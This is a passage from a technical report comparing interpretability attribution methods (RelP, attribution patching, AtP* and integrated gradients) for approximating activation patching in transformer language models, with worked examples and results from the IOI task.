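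Averaging can also hide a component's effects. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its signed average is zero. Kramár and colleagues found that true effects often cancel this way across IOI prompts, so they average absolute values instead. The signed average in RelP's formula is better for finding components that consistently push the metric in one direction, but the absolute average is less likely to miss components whose effects vary in sign.

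The savings in compute matter most for neurons. The models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, few enough to patch one at a time on a handful of prompts, but they have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Which prompt supplies the coefficient

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take the coefficient from the original input, so their score estimates what happens when a component receives its patch value. Li and Subramani go in the other direction. If $x$ is the clean prompt and $x'$ the corrupted one, their score is

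$$\big(n(x) - n(x')\big)^\top \rho_n(x')$$

which estimates how much of the correct behaviour returns when one component gets its clean value back. The signs also differ. A component that supports the right answer scores negative in the first version and positive in the second.

The two directions can disagree even when both estimates are exact. Suppose two components each have a value of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

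| Metric | Effect of corrupting one component | Effect of restoring one component |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two (both necessary) | −1 | 0 |
| Maximum of the two (either sufficient) | 0 | +1 |

LRP coefficients can be just as one-sided. In a product, each factor's coefficient is proportional to the other factor, so if both factors are zero on the corrupted prompt, both coefficients are zero and neither component appears in the ranking. Coefficients should therefore come from the clean prompt if the mechanism may need several parts at once, and from the corrupted prompt if its parts may be redundant.

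Whichever prompt is chosen, the coefficient should come from the run that receives the patch, and any activation patching used to check the scores should go in the same direction. Accuracy may also depend on the direction. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved version of attribution patching did notably worse on IOI when they restored clean activations than when they corrupted them, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report results for only one direction, so it isn't known whether RelP has the same problem.

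### A patch input or a zero baseline

Free-form text often has no obvious patch input. One can then use zero as the patch activation, as Arora and colleagues do, so the score is the negative of the component's relevance.

The baseline changes what the score measures. Suppose a head always adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", whoever gives the drink. Its activation is the same on the original and patch inputs, so its score is zero when the patch input is the baseline. With a zero baseline its score is 2, although it doesn't help the model choose between the names. A matched patch input is therefore better for explaining how a model distinguishes two cases, while a zero baseline also counts components that contribute equally to both.

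The component's average activation can also serve as the baseline. Li and Subramani compared it with zero by switching off whole circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and the drops in accuracy under the two baselines were highly correlated. But they tested large sets of components, and the scores of individual components could still depend on the baseline.

The baseline also determines whether conservation has any bearing on patching. Taken together, the coefficients for one layer describe a linear function of that layer's activations,

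$$\tilde m(a) = b + \sum_i a_i\,\rho_i$$

where $b$ is a constant that makes $\tilde m$ equal the real metric on the original prompt. If every rule works by holding a factor constant, this function is the replacement model with its constants frozen at their original values. Adding up the RelP scores for the layer gives

$$\sum_i \big(a_i^{\text{patch}} - a_i^{\text{orig}}\big)\rho_i = \tilde m(a^{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{orig}})$$

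Patching the whole layer in the real model changes the metric by $m(x_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{orig}})$. The two totals differ by $\tilde m(a^{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{patch}})$, the error from computing the patch prompt's output with the original prompt's divisors and sigmoids. Conservation does not bound this error.

The difference appears even with a single neuron whose output, SiLU(A + B), is the metric. Components A and B are 3 and −1 on the original prompt and 0.5 and 0 on the patch prompt. The neuron's input on the original prompt is 2, so the identity rule gives both components a coefficient of 0.88.

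| | RelP, patch input | True effect | RelP, zero baseline | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A only | −2.20 | −1.95 | −2.64 | −2.03 |
| Replace B only | +0.88 | +1.10 | +0.88 | +1.10 |
| Replace both (sum of scores) | −1.32 | −1.45 | −1.76 | −1.76 |

A correct total is weak evidence that the individual scores are right. The scores with the zero baseline add up to exactly the right total, as conservation requires, but the score for A is off by 0.61. The score for A is closer with the patch input, even though the total is wrong.

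### Checks on the code and on the scores

Three checks catch different mistakes. The one that takes the least compute is to compare the modified model's logits with the original model's. A model with no edits also passes, so this check can't detect a rule that someone forgot to apply.

Summing the relevances can reveal a missing rule. With a zero baseline and all biases set to zero, as Arras and colleagues suggest, the relevances of the input embeddings should sum to the metric that the model then produces. If the normalisation rule is missing, the total will be close to zero, and if the half-rule is missing from a gated model, the total will usually be far from the metric. The test requires constant attention weights, because neither the ordinary gradient nor AttnLRP conserves relevance through attention. To use the settings of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, one can run the test with constant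 attention weights and then remove the rule that holds them constant.

Passing both checks shows that the code implements the rules. Testing whether the resulting scores predict the effects of patching requires patching some components. Patching only the top-ranked components would miss important ones that the estimate ranked too low, so the sample should also include some from the middle and bottom of the ranking and, in gated models, some from early layers.

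Kramár and colleagues also test how large an effect the ranking could have missed. They patch random subsets of components together, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component outside the top of the list, they compare the average effect of the subsets with and without it. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest missed effect. At 3%, a thousand runs include each component about 30 times, however many components there are.

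The method assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. When components interact, it has a bias proportional to the inclusion probability, which is a reason to keep the subsets small. It does not depend on where the ranking came from, so it works for RelP scores without changes.

### Correlation with activation patching on the IOI task

The main evidence that RelP approximates patching comes from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' experiment on IOI. They built 100 prompt pairs from three templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each patch input swaps only the subject and the indirect object. The metric is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the patch answer.

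The evaluation used activation patching, attribution patching (AtP in the table) and RelP to score the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models. It then compared the AtP and RelP scores with the activation patching scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| Model | MLP outputs, AtP | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, AtP | Attention outputs, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
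|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
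| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Average | 0.482 | 0.926 | 0.816 | 0.911 | 0.612 | 0.840 |

RelP does better than the gradient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where the correlation is 0.979 for the gradient and 0.962 for RelP. The gains are largest for MLP outputs, most of all in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956.

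For attention outputs, RelP and the gradient method are within about 0.03 of each other in six of the eight models. The gradient method already worked well on these outputs, so RelP had little to improve. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues think choosing the rules for attention more carefully might help.

RelP's MLP scores in GPT-2 Small correlate with patching at 0.992, although RelP, like the gradient method, makes a linear estimate from a single point. A good linear estimate therefore exists, and the problem with gradients seems to be the slope they supply. This is some evidence against Nanda's conjecture that gradients fail because the first MLP's outputs are too much like separate points. GPT-2 has no gates, so the improvement must come from the constant divisor, the identity rule for GELU, or both.

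Qwen2-7B is the largest model in the test and the one where RelP does worst, with correlations between 0.549 and 0.622. Squaring these shows that the estimate accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variance. Depth is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2-7B has only four more layers than Qwen2-0.5B (28 versus 24), and RelP does much better on GPT-2 Large, which has 36. The half-rule can't be the whole explanation either, since it applies to both Qwen2 models. In all three families with more than one size, RelP's correlation for the residual stream falls as the models grow. But the test includes only one 7-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether Qwen2-7B is an exception or whether RelP does poorly on larger models in general.

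### What the correlations leave out

Pearson correlation does not depend on scale, so it would still be 1 if every RelP score were half the true effect. The experiment therefore supports using RelP to compare components, but not treating a score of −0.5 as a prediction that the metric will drop by 0.5.

The correlation also depends heavily on a few extreme values. Suppose that among 100 components, one has a true effect of 10, another has an effect of 2, and the rest have none. An estimate that gets the largest effect right but scores the second component zero has a correlation of 0.98, even though it misses the second most important component. If the estimate is instead perfect except for a score of 50 on one component with no effect, the correlation falls to 0.19.

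Such outliers may be much of the reason the correlation for GPT-2 Large is only 0.006. In their plots for that model and GPT-2 Small, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first MLP as a place where attribution patching is unreliable. A few bad scores there could make the correlation very low even if the other MLP scores are reasonable. Anyone repeating the experiment could settle this by reporting rank correlations and the share of the truly largest components that each method finds.

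The components in the correlation experiment are also the ones for which we least need an estimate, because patching every layer of a small model at every position of a short prompt takes only a few hundred runs. Estimates are most useful for neurons and learned features, which the experiment doesn't include. Good results for whole MLP outputs don't guarantee good results for single neurons, because holding the divisor constant helps most when the patch is large.

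There is also only one task, and its three templates are almost the same sentence. The repeated name comes first in every original prompt. Such closely matched prompts also suit the normalisation rule. A pair of unrelated sentences, or a question that the model answers from stored facts, would be a harder test. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small and medium-sized models on tasks with ready-made patch inputs and one-token answers.

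Outside IOI in small models, there is some evidence that the methods disagree. Li and Subramani scored attention heads and MLP blocks in five models on six tasks with RelP and a version of integrated gradients, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.36. They didn't compare either method's scores with activation patching, so the result doesn't show which is wrong. Part of the disagreement may come from their settings. Their RelP held the attention weights constant and took its coefficients from the corrupted prompt, while integrated gradients used the ordinary backward pass at points along the path between the two prompts.

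### How AtP\* repaired the gradient

A year before RelP, Kramár and colleagues tried to fix attribution patching while still using gradients. Their variant, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly for patched queries and keys, and blocks one layer's gradient at a time.

For a query, they combine the patch prompt's query with the original prompt's keys, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. Patching each key separately and recomputing all the weights would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key's score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to one another, so they can all be updated with a single scaling factor per key. This makes the time proportional to the square of the length, as it is for attention itself.

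Blocking layers takes more compute, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number of extra backward passes. In Pythia-12B, blocking layers recovered three neurons that attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect on the output was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so later layers cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect paths.

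Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative, including patching components in random order, in random subsets and in blocks, and AtP\* improved on it. It was only somewhat less effective on a random pair of sentences from a web corpus than on prompts designed to isolate one behaviour.

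They recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For averages over many pairs, they keep the softmax repair for attention components and use plain attribution patching for neurons, because cancellation depends on the prompt and matters less in an average.

This result is much more favourable to the gradient than the correlations in the IOI table, where attribution patching is nearly useless for MLP outputs in two of the GPT-2 models. The size of the components probably explains much of the difference. Kramár and colleagues scored single neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of single heads, and they doubted that attribution patching would work as well for whole layers. They also compared the ranks of effects instead of their sizes, so a few scores that were far too large would have changed their results little.

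Their analysis of normalisation supports this reading. They considered a model that does nothing except scale a vector to length one, and placed the original vector at (1, 0) and the patched one at $(x, y)$. The errors of the two linear estimates, measured as distances from the true output, are

$$\epsilon_{\text{gradient}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x + y^2)}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{constant}} = \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 1\right|$$

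With a constant divisor, the error depends only on how much the length changes. With the gradient, it also depends on the direction.

| Patched vector | Angle to the original | Gradient error | Constant-divisor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 90° | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 60° | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 6° | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Holding the divisor constant is nearly always better when the angle is above 60°, and often worse when the patched vector stays close to the original. Kramár and colleagues expected it to help for the residual stream but to be generally unhelpful for almost all the components in their own study, and they left the experiment to others. The IOI results support the first prediction, with an average gain of 0.23 for the residual stream, although RelP also changes the activation functions. The second prediction, which covers single heads and neurons, remains open and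 matters more for anyone using RelP to rank neurons.

RelP and AtP\* mostly correct the gradient in different parts of the model. AtP\* corrects it for the softmax but not for normalisation, and RelP, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use it, does the reverse. One could combine them by multiplying the exact change in attention weights by RelP's coefficient for those weights. The attention weights can't then be held constant, because the backward pass has to send a signal to them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with plain attribution patching but not with AtP\*, so we don't know whether the combination beats either method.

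### Writing rules for each new architecture

Someone also has to implement the chosen rules for each new architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes how existing LRP software handles this. The general-purpose library Zennit attaches rules to a model's modules, such as its linear and normalisation layers, and an unfamiliar module needs a new rule. LxT, the software for AttnLRP, has a modified copy of each model it supports. At the time, it supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers.

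DynamicLRP attaches rules to basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than to whole modules. New modules keep appearing in model architectures, but they consist of a fairly stable set of operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and doesn't require the user to modify the model. It passes relevance instead of gradients through the computation graph, the record of operations that a library like PyTorch keeps for backpropagation.

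The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of $a + b$ with respect to either input is 1, so PyTorch doesn't store $a$ or $b$, but an LRP rule that divides relevance in proportion to the inputs requires both. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and continues backward through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then calculates the postponed relevance and passes it through the operations it has already visited. Residual connections can make promises depend on one another in a circle, so the algorithm also has to postpone some operations until others are ready.

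Lee and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on 15 architectures, including Mamba and the speech model Whisper, and its rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the models' graphs. They also report that its explanations are about as faithful as those of specialised software. On the image model VGG, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on a perturbation-based measure, compared with 1.69 for the specialised version. These tests concern input pixels and tokens, so they don't show how well the coefficients would predict the effects of patching internal components.

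How well RelP approximates activation patching depends heavily on the rule chosen for each operation. Lee and Millan Arias illustrate the problem of missing inputs with a rule for addition that divides relevance in proportion to absolute size. Suppose the residual stream has a value of 5 in one coordinate, a layer adds −3, and the result of 2 has a relevance of 2. The rule gives the stream 1.25 and the layer 0.75. Dividing these by the activations gives propagation coefficients of 0.25 and −0.25, although both true coefficients are 1. RelP would then underestimate the effect of patching the stream by a factor of four and get the sign wrong for the layer. Every transformer layer contains two such additions. Under the 0-rule, both coefficients are exactly 1, so the stop-gradient implementation doesn't need the inputs $a$ and $b$, and the problem that promises solve doesn't arise.

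Working with individual operations also makes some rules harder to choose. A multiplication may apply a gate, weight a value vector by attention, or divide by the norm, and the rules for these cases differ. Software that works this way must either detect the case or treat all multiplications alike. For a researcher who studies one model family, adding a few stop-gradients by hand is less work and makes the choice of rules explicit.

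## How integrated gradients handles the same problem

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the model's ordinary gradients at several points between the original and patch activations, so it needs no backward rules for particular architectures. For a single component, this average gives the exact effect of activation patching, however nonlinear the model is. This exactness is harder to keep when scoring thousands of components at once.

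### Why averaging deals with saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with a function that equals its input up to 1 and is flat after that. As the input goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so using it attributes none of the change to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the true change of 1.

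Averaging also corrects the opposite error, where the gradient gives too large an effect. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(y-1, 0)$. When $y$ rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.1, but the gradient at 1.1 is 1, so multiplying it by the change in $y$ gives 1.1. IG gives 0.1, because the gradient is zero until $y$ reaches 1. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses this example against gradient × activation, but the input printed in the paper is just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the error doesn't occur.

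### The summation axiom and implementation invariance

IG satisfies what this report calls the summation axiom, and what Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The scores add up to the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = m(x_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{orig}})$$

Each small step along the path between the two prompts changes the output by the gradient times the step. IG adds up these changes, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus its scores sum to the total difference in output. If only one input differs between the prompts and the output changes, that input must receive a nonzero score. In the saturation example, the plain gradient gives such an input a score of zero.

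IG is also implementation invariant, because networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, whatever intermediate steps they use. LRP's attributions can depend on those steps, as the product of 2, 3 and 4 showed. With a zero baseline, IG gives each factor 8 in either order of multiplication.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) treats attribution as a property of the function alone, so implementation invariance holds automatically. Attribution to internal components also depends on the network, because two networks can compute the same function with different neurons. For a given layer, implementation invariance can only require that the scores don't depend on how one writes the computations before and after that layer.

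Integrating gradients along any smooth path between the two inputs also satisfies both axioms. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike, but the Shapley–Shubik method from economics also does so by averaging over several paths. Suppose the output is the smaller of two variables, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to the first variable because it is smaller all along the line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Neither method predicts the effects of patching, since setting either variable back to zero lowers the output by 1.

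### Where IG and LRP agree

For a linear function $m = b + \sum_i w_i a_i$, the gradient is $w_i$ at every point, so its average is also $w_i$. The 0-rule's propagation coefficient is $w_i$ as well. IG, attribution patching and RelP therefore all give

$$\big(a_i^{\text{patch}} - a_i^{\text{orig}}\big)\,w_i$$

Arora and colleagues use this in their argument for RelP, because their rules make attention and normalisation linear.

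With a zero baseline, the agreement extends to some nonlinear operations. For a product $ab$, the factors at a point on the path are $\alpha a$ and $\alpha b$. The gradient for $a$ is $\alpha b$, which averages $\tfrac12 b$ over the path, the same coefficient as in the half-rule. For an activation function with $f(0) = 0$, IG gives the input a score of $f(x)$, which is its relevance under the identity rule. Both rules can therefore be read as IG from zero, applied to one operation at a time. The results can differ over a chain of operations because IG follows one path through the whole chain. It therefore gives 8, 8 and 8 for the three factors, while repeated equal splits give 6, 6 and 12.

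A zero baseline can make IG very inaccurate at normalisation layers. Suppose RMSNorm receives the vector (3, 4), with a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 in its divisor. The first normalised coordinate is 0.85 and stays there until the vector has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original length, so almost all the change happens below that length. Ten gradients taken at 10% to 100% of the vector, in steps of 10%, give scores that add up to about 0.0001 instead of 0.85. Ten gradients from 0% to 90% give about 95, because the slope at zero is enormous. The LN-rule gives 0.85 from one backward pass. The problem particularly affects IG on the last residual stream. Using a matched patch prompt as the baseline largely avoids it, because the stream never gets close to zero.

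### Exact for a component that moves alone

Let $f$ be the metric as a function of one scalar activation $n$, as in the derivation of attribution patching. Write $\Delta = n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}}$. By the chain rule, $\Delta f'$ is the rate at which the metric changes along the path, so

$$\Delta \int_0^1 f'(n_{\text{orig}} + \alpha\Delta)\,d\alpha = f(n_{\text{patch}}) - f(n_{\text{orig}}) = c(n)$$

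The right-hand side is, by definition, the activation patching effect. For a vector such as a head's output, the same argument shows that the sum of the coordinates' scores is exact, though the individual scores may not be.

Integrated gradients gives the true change for the SiLU patch from 2 to −2, where both the gradient and the identity rule did badly. SiLU's slope averages 0.5 over that range, and multiplying by the distance of −4 gives −2.0.

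| Estimate for the patch from 2 to −2 | Value |
|---|---|
| True change and exact IG | −2.00 |
| Gradient at 2 | −4.36 |
| Identity rule at 2 | −3.52 |
| IG, five steps, including −2 but not 2 | −1.53 |
| IG, ten steps, including −2 but not 2 | −1.76 |
| IG, ten steps, including 2 but not −2 | −2.24 |
| IG, ten steps at the midpoints of equal intervals | −2.00 |

With few steps, the placement of the points matters. Marks and colleagues include the patch activation and leave out the original one, while Arora and colleagues do the opposite. Either choice gives an error of 12% here, because SiLU's slope is very different at the two ends. Midpoints are exact here because of SiLU's symmetry. For smooth functions in general, midpoints tend to be more accurate than points that include only one end, and they need no more passes.

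### Moving many components at once

Activation patching gives the exact effect of one component in a single forward pass, so there is no reason to use integrated gradients (IG) for that. IG saves compute only when one backward pass per step scores many components, which requires interpolating them all together. The scores then still add up to the exact total effect, but the score for each component may not be exact.

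The neuron from the previous section outputs SiLU(A + B), which is the metric. A goes from 3 to 0.5 and B from −1 to 0.

| | True effect | Gradient | RelP | IG, A and B moved together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A only | −1.95 | −2.73 | −2.20 | −2.42 |
| Replace B only | +1.10 | +1.09 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| Replace both (sum of scores) | −1.45 | −1.64 | −1.32 | −1.45 |

Only IG gets the total right, but RelP's estimate is closer for A and the gradient's is closer for B. IG's path takes the neuron's input from 2 to 0.5, so IG never samples the flatter part of SiLU near −0.5, where patching A alone would take the input.

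Dhamdhere and colleagues' own experiment fits this explanation. They scored filters in the image network GoogleNet on 100 images and compared the scores with the effect of removing one filter at a time. Conductance, their version of IG for internal units, had a correlation of 0.79 with those effects, compared with 0.92 for gradient × activation. They consider this an artefact, because removing a single filter resembles taking a gradient. But activation patching also replaces one component at a time, and gradient × activation was better at predicting the effects of that kind of change.

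Using more steps doesn't reduce this kind of error. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) tested a small classifier of handwritten digits. They took the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their values on a black image and reset them to those values. They measured error as the difference between the resulting change in the output and the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 with ten steps, 255.7 with a hundred and 255.3 with a single gradient. DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that also uses backward rules, had an error of 145.7 with its default rules. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against relying on the single gradient elsewhere, since saturation can make it very inaccurate.

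### Points the model never meets

IG also evaluates the model at activations that no prompt produces. A blend of the embeddings for "Mary" and "John" isn't the embedding of any name, and the model never processed it in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about Shapley–Shubik, which mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline.

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact total depends only on the two ends of the path, so odd behaviour in between does not change it. That behaviour can still change how the total is divided among components that move together, and a bumpy function requires more steps to integrate accurately. RelP avoids the problem because it takes its coefficients from a real prompt.

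### Three versions for internal components

Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for a model's inputs, and later work extended it to internal components in different ways. In the formulas below, $e_\alpha$ is a blend of the two prompts' token embeddings, going from the original prompt at $\alpha = 0$ to the patch prompt at $\alpha = 1$. A component's activation when the model runs on that blend is $n(e_\alpha)$.

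**Conductance** keeps the path over the inputs and counts only the part of the attribution that flows through the component. Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote it as a sum over input coordinates $x_i$:

$$\text{Cond}(n) = \sum_i \big(x_i^{\text{patch}} - x_i^{\text{orig}}\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\,\frac{\partial n}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Their implementation scaled poorly, which is why they used only 100 images in that experiment. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed that $x_i^{\text{patch}} - x_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the rate at which input $i$ moves along the path. Summing over $i$ with the chain rule leaves the rate at which the component itself moves:

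$$\text{Cond}(n) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\cdot\frac{dn}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{e_{k/K}}\!\cdot\big(n(e_{k/K}) - n(e_{(k-1)/K})\big)$$

**IG over inputs** comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It averages the gradient along the same path and multiplies by the component's total change:

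$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}}\big)^\top \frac1K\sum_{k} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{e_{k/K}}$$

They use it to score the connections between components and call the method EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

**IG over activations**, from Marks and colleagues, leaves the original prompt in place and interpolates the component's own activation:

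$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}}\big)^\top \frac1K\sum_{k} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\right|_{n \,=\, n_{\text{orig}} + \frac kK (n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{orig}})}$$

Marks and colleagues print their formula without the factor $1/K$. With $K = 10$, the formula as printed makes every score ten times larger. This doesn't change the ranking, but it can change which scores pass a fixed threshold.

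The three versions give different results in a small example where the metric is $ab$, with $a = x$ and $b = x^2$, and the patch changes $x$ from 1 to 0.

| | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, one at a time | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Conductance | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
| IG over inputs | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.83 |
| IG over activations, moved together | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |

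The metric falls by 1, so conductance and IG over activations satisfy the summation axiom, but IG over inputs doesn't. Arora and colleagues call the path integral in IG over inputs misspecified. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in $b$, although $b$ changes fastest near $x = 1$, where the gradient with respect to $b$ is largest. IG over inputs equals conductance if the component changes at a constant rate along the path, and otherwise approximates it.

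Conductance satisfies the completeness axiom only for layers that carry everything from input to output. The MLP neurons in one transformer block don't, because the residual stream bypasses them, so their conductances add up only to the part of the output change that flows through them. When IG over activations interpolates a set of neurons together, their scores add up to the effect of patching all of them at once. For all the neurons in one MLP, this is the effect of patching the whole MLP.

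Conductance and IG over activations are both implementation invariant once the components to score are fixed. Conductance follows a straight line over the inputs, but that line usually becomes a curve in a hidden layer, so conductance no longer guarantees that interchangeable neurons are treated alike. IG over activations keeps this guarantee within a layer, but it uses a different path for each layer, so its scores for different layers don't divide up a single path integral.

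Conductance uses the same backward passes as IG over inputs, since the activations it needs come from the same runs. So there is little reason to score components with IG over inputs instead, except for compatibility with existing results.

### How many passes each method takes

In Arora and colleagues' comparison, IG takes ten backward passes and RelP takes one. The gap can be much larger when scoring the whole model. Marks and colleagues point out that IG over activations can't score two components in the same pass if one is downstream of the other, so the number of backward passes grows with the number of steps times the depth. Scoring the MLP neurons in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers would take the following numbers of backward passes.

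| Method | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching or RelP | 1 | 1 |
| Conductance or IG over inputs, five steps | 5 | 5 |
| IG over activations, ten steps | 10 | 320 |

The passes for late layers are short because they cover only the layers that follow, so 320 passes take about as much compute as 160 full ones. Running several steps as a batch saves time but not computation.

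The right number of steps for a deep model is uncertain. Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 gradient calls when attributing to inputs. Hanna and colleagues use five steps for GPT-2 Small, and Marks and colleagues use ten for Pythia-70M. Arora and colleagues also use ten for Llama 3.1 8B, a much deeper model. They cite a 2024 paper by Makino and colleagues as evidence that IG is noisy on deep models and needs a lot of compute to be accurate. The finding that ten steps do as well as a hundred comes from the small digit classifier, so it is weak evidence about a 32-layer transformer.

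Hanna and colleagues compared their IG scores with activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. The correlation was above 0.8 on every task and always higher than the plain gradient's. But the total error wasn't consistently smaller, and the plain gradient's ranking of all the connections was closer to patching's. IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50. These results don't show whether five steps were too few, because IG over inputs would still be an approximation with any number of steps.

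By the summation axiom, the scores for conductance, or for IG over activations on a whole residual stream, should add up to the difference in the metric between the two prompts. Two forward passes give that difference exactly, so the sum is easy to check. If it doesn't match, there are too few steps or they are badly placed. As with RelP, the individual scores can be wrong even when the sum is correct.

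### What each method requires

IG works on any differentiable model without modification, given a baseline and a number of steps, whereas RelP requires a rule for each nonlinear operation but no path. RelP still needs a patch activation or zero to compute the activation difference, but its coefficient depends only on the original prompt. One backward pass of RelP can therefore serve any number of patch prompts, while IG must follow a new path for each.

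IG also works with some metrics that standard RelP can't use, such as the KL divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the original ones. This metric applies to any task and doesn't require choosing two answers to compare. On the original prompt the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Hanna and colleagues note that this makes attribution patching useless for this metric, while IG still has nonzero gradients at the blended inputs. RelP's backward pass starts from the same zero gradient at the logits, so all its coefficients would be zero. Computing the coefficients on the patch prompt instead would avoid this.

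### IG applied one module at a time

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) combines IG with LRP's layer-by-layer attribution. Its method, layer-wise integrated gradients, applies IG separately to each layer's attention and MLP modules, so it doesn't need a rule for every operation inside them.

IG needs a single number to explain, but a module outputs a vector. They therefore explain how far the output moves from its baseline value, measured by the length of the difference. Dividing each contribution by the total turns the contributions into shares that sum to one. If $s_{ijh}$ is token $i$'s share of head $h$'s output at position $j$, and $t_{hj}$ is that head's share of the change in the layer's output there, token $i$'s share for the whole layer is

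$$C_{ij} = \sum_h s_{ijh}\,t_{hj}, \qquad \sum_i C_{ij} = 1$$

Suppose one head takes 70% of its output from token A and 30% from token B, and a second head takes 20% from A and 80% from B. If the first head supplies 60% of the change in the layer's output and the second supplies 40%, A's share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.5, and B's share is also 0.5.

The shares sum to one by construction, so their sum is not evidence that they are correct. Suzuki and colleagues check them against the result of applying IG to the whole layer. On BERT-base, the choice of attention baseline affected the agreement far more than the choice of MLP baseline did. One of the best attention baselines set every token to the embedding of the token at position $j$. That token then doesn't change along the path and scores zero, so they estimate its share separately and rescale the others.

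The method maps how information moves between tokens within a layer. It can't replace RelP for circuit discovery as it stands, because the length of a change counts all directions equally, including those that don't affect the metric. The composed shares also cover only paths through the heads, so they leave out what a token's own vector contributes through the residual connection.

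## Which method finds better circuits

Activation patching replaces one component at a time, but a test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once. A ranking can therefore match activation patching closely and still produce a poor circuit, for example by leaving out two heads that can each compensate for the loss of the other. Comparing methods by the quality of their circuits requires building circuits from their rankings and testing them. Researchers have done this for RelP and IG on subject-verb agreement, and for a larger set of methods on a public benchmark.

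### Learned features in Pythia-70M

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with IG on learned features in Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained. From an activation vector $x$, a sparse autoencoder computes the features

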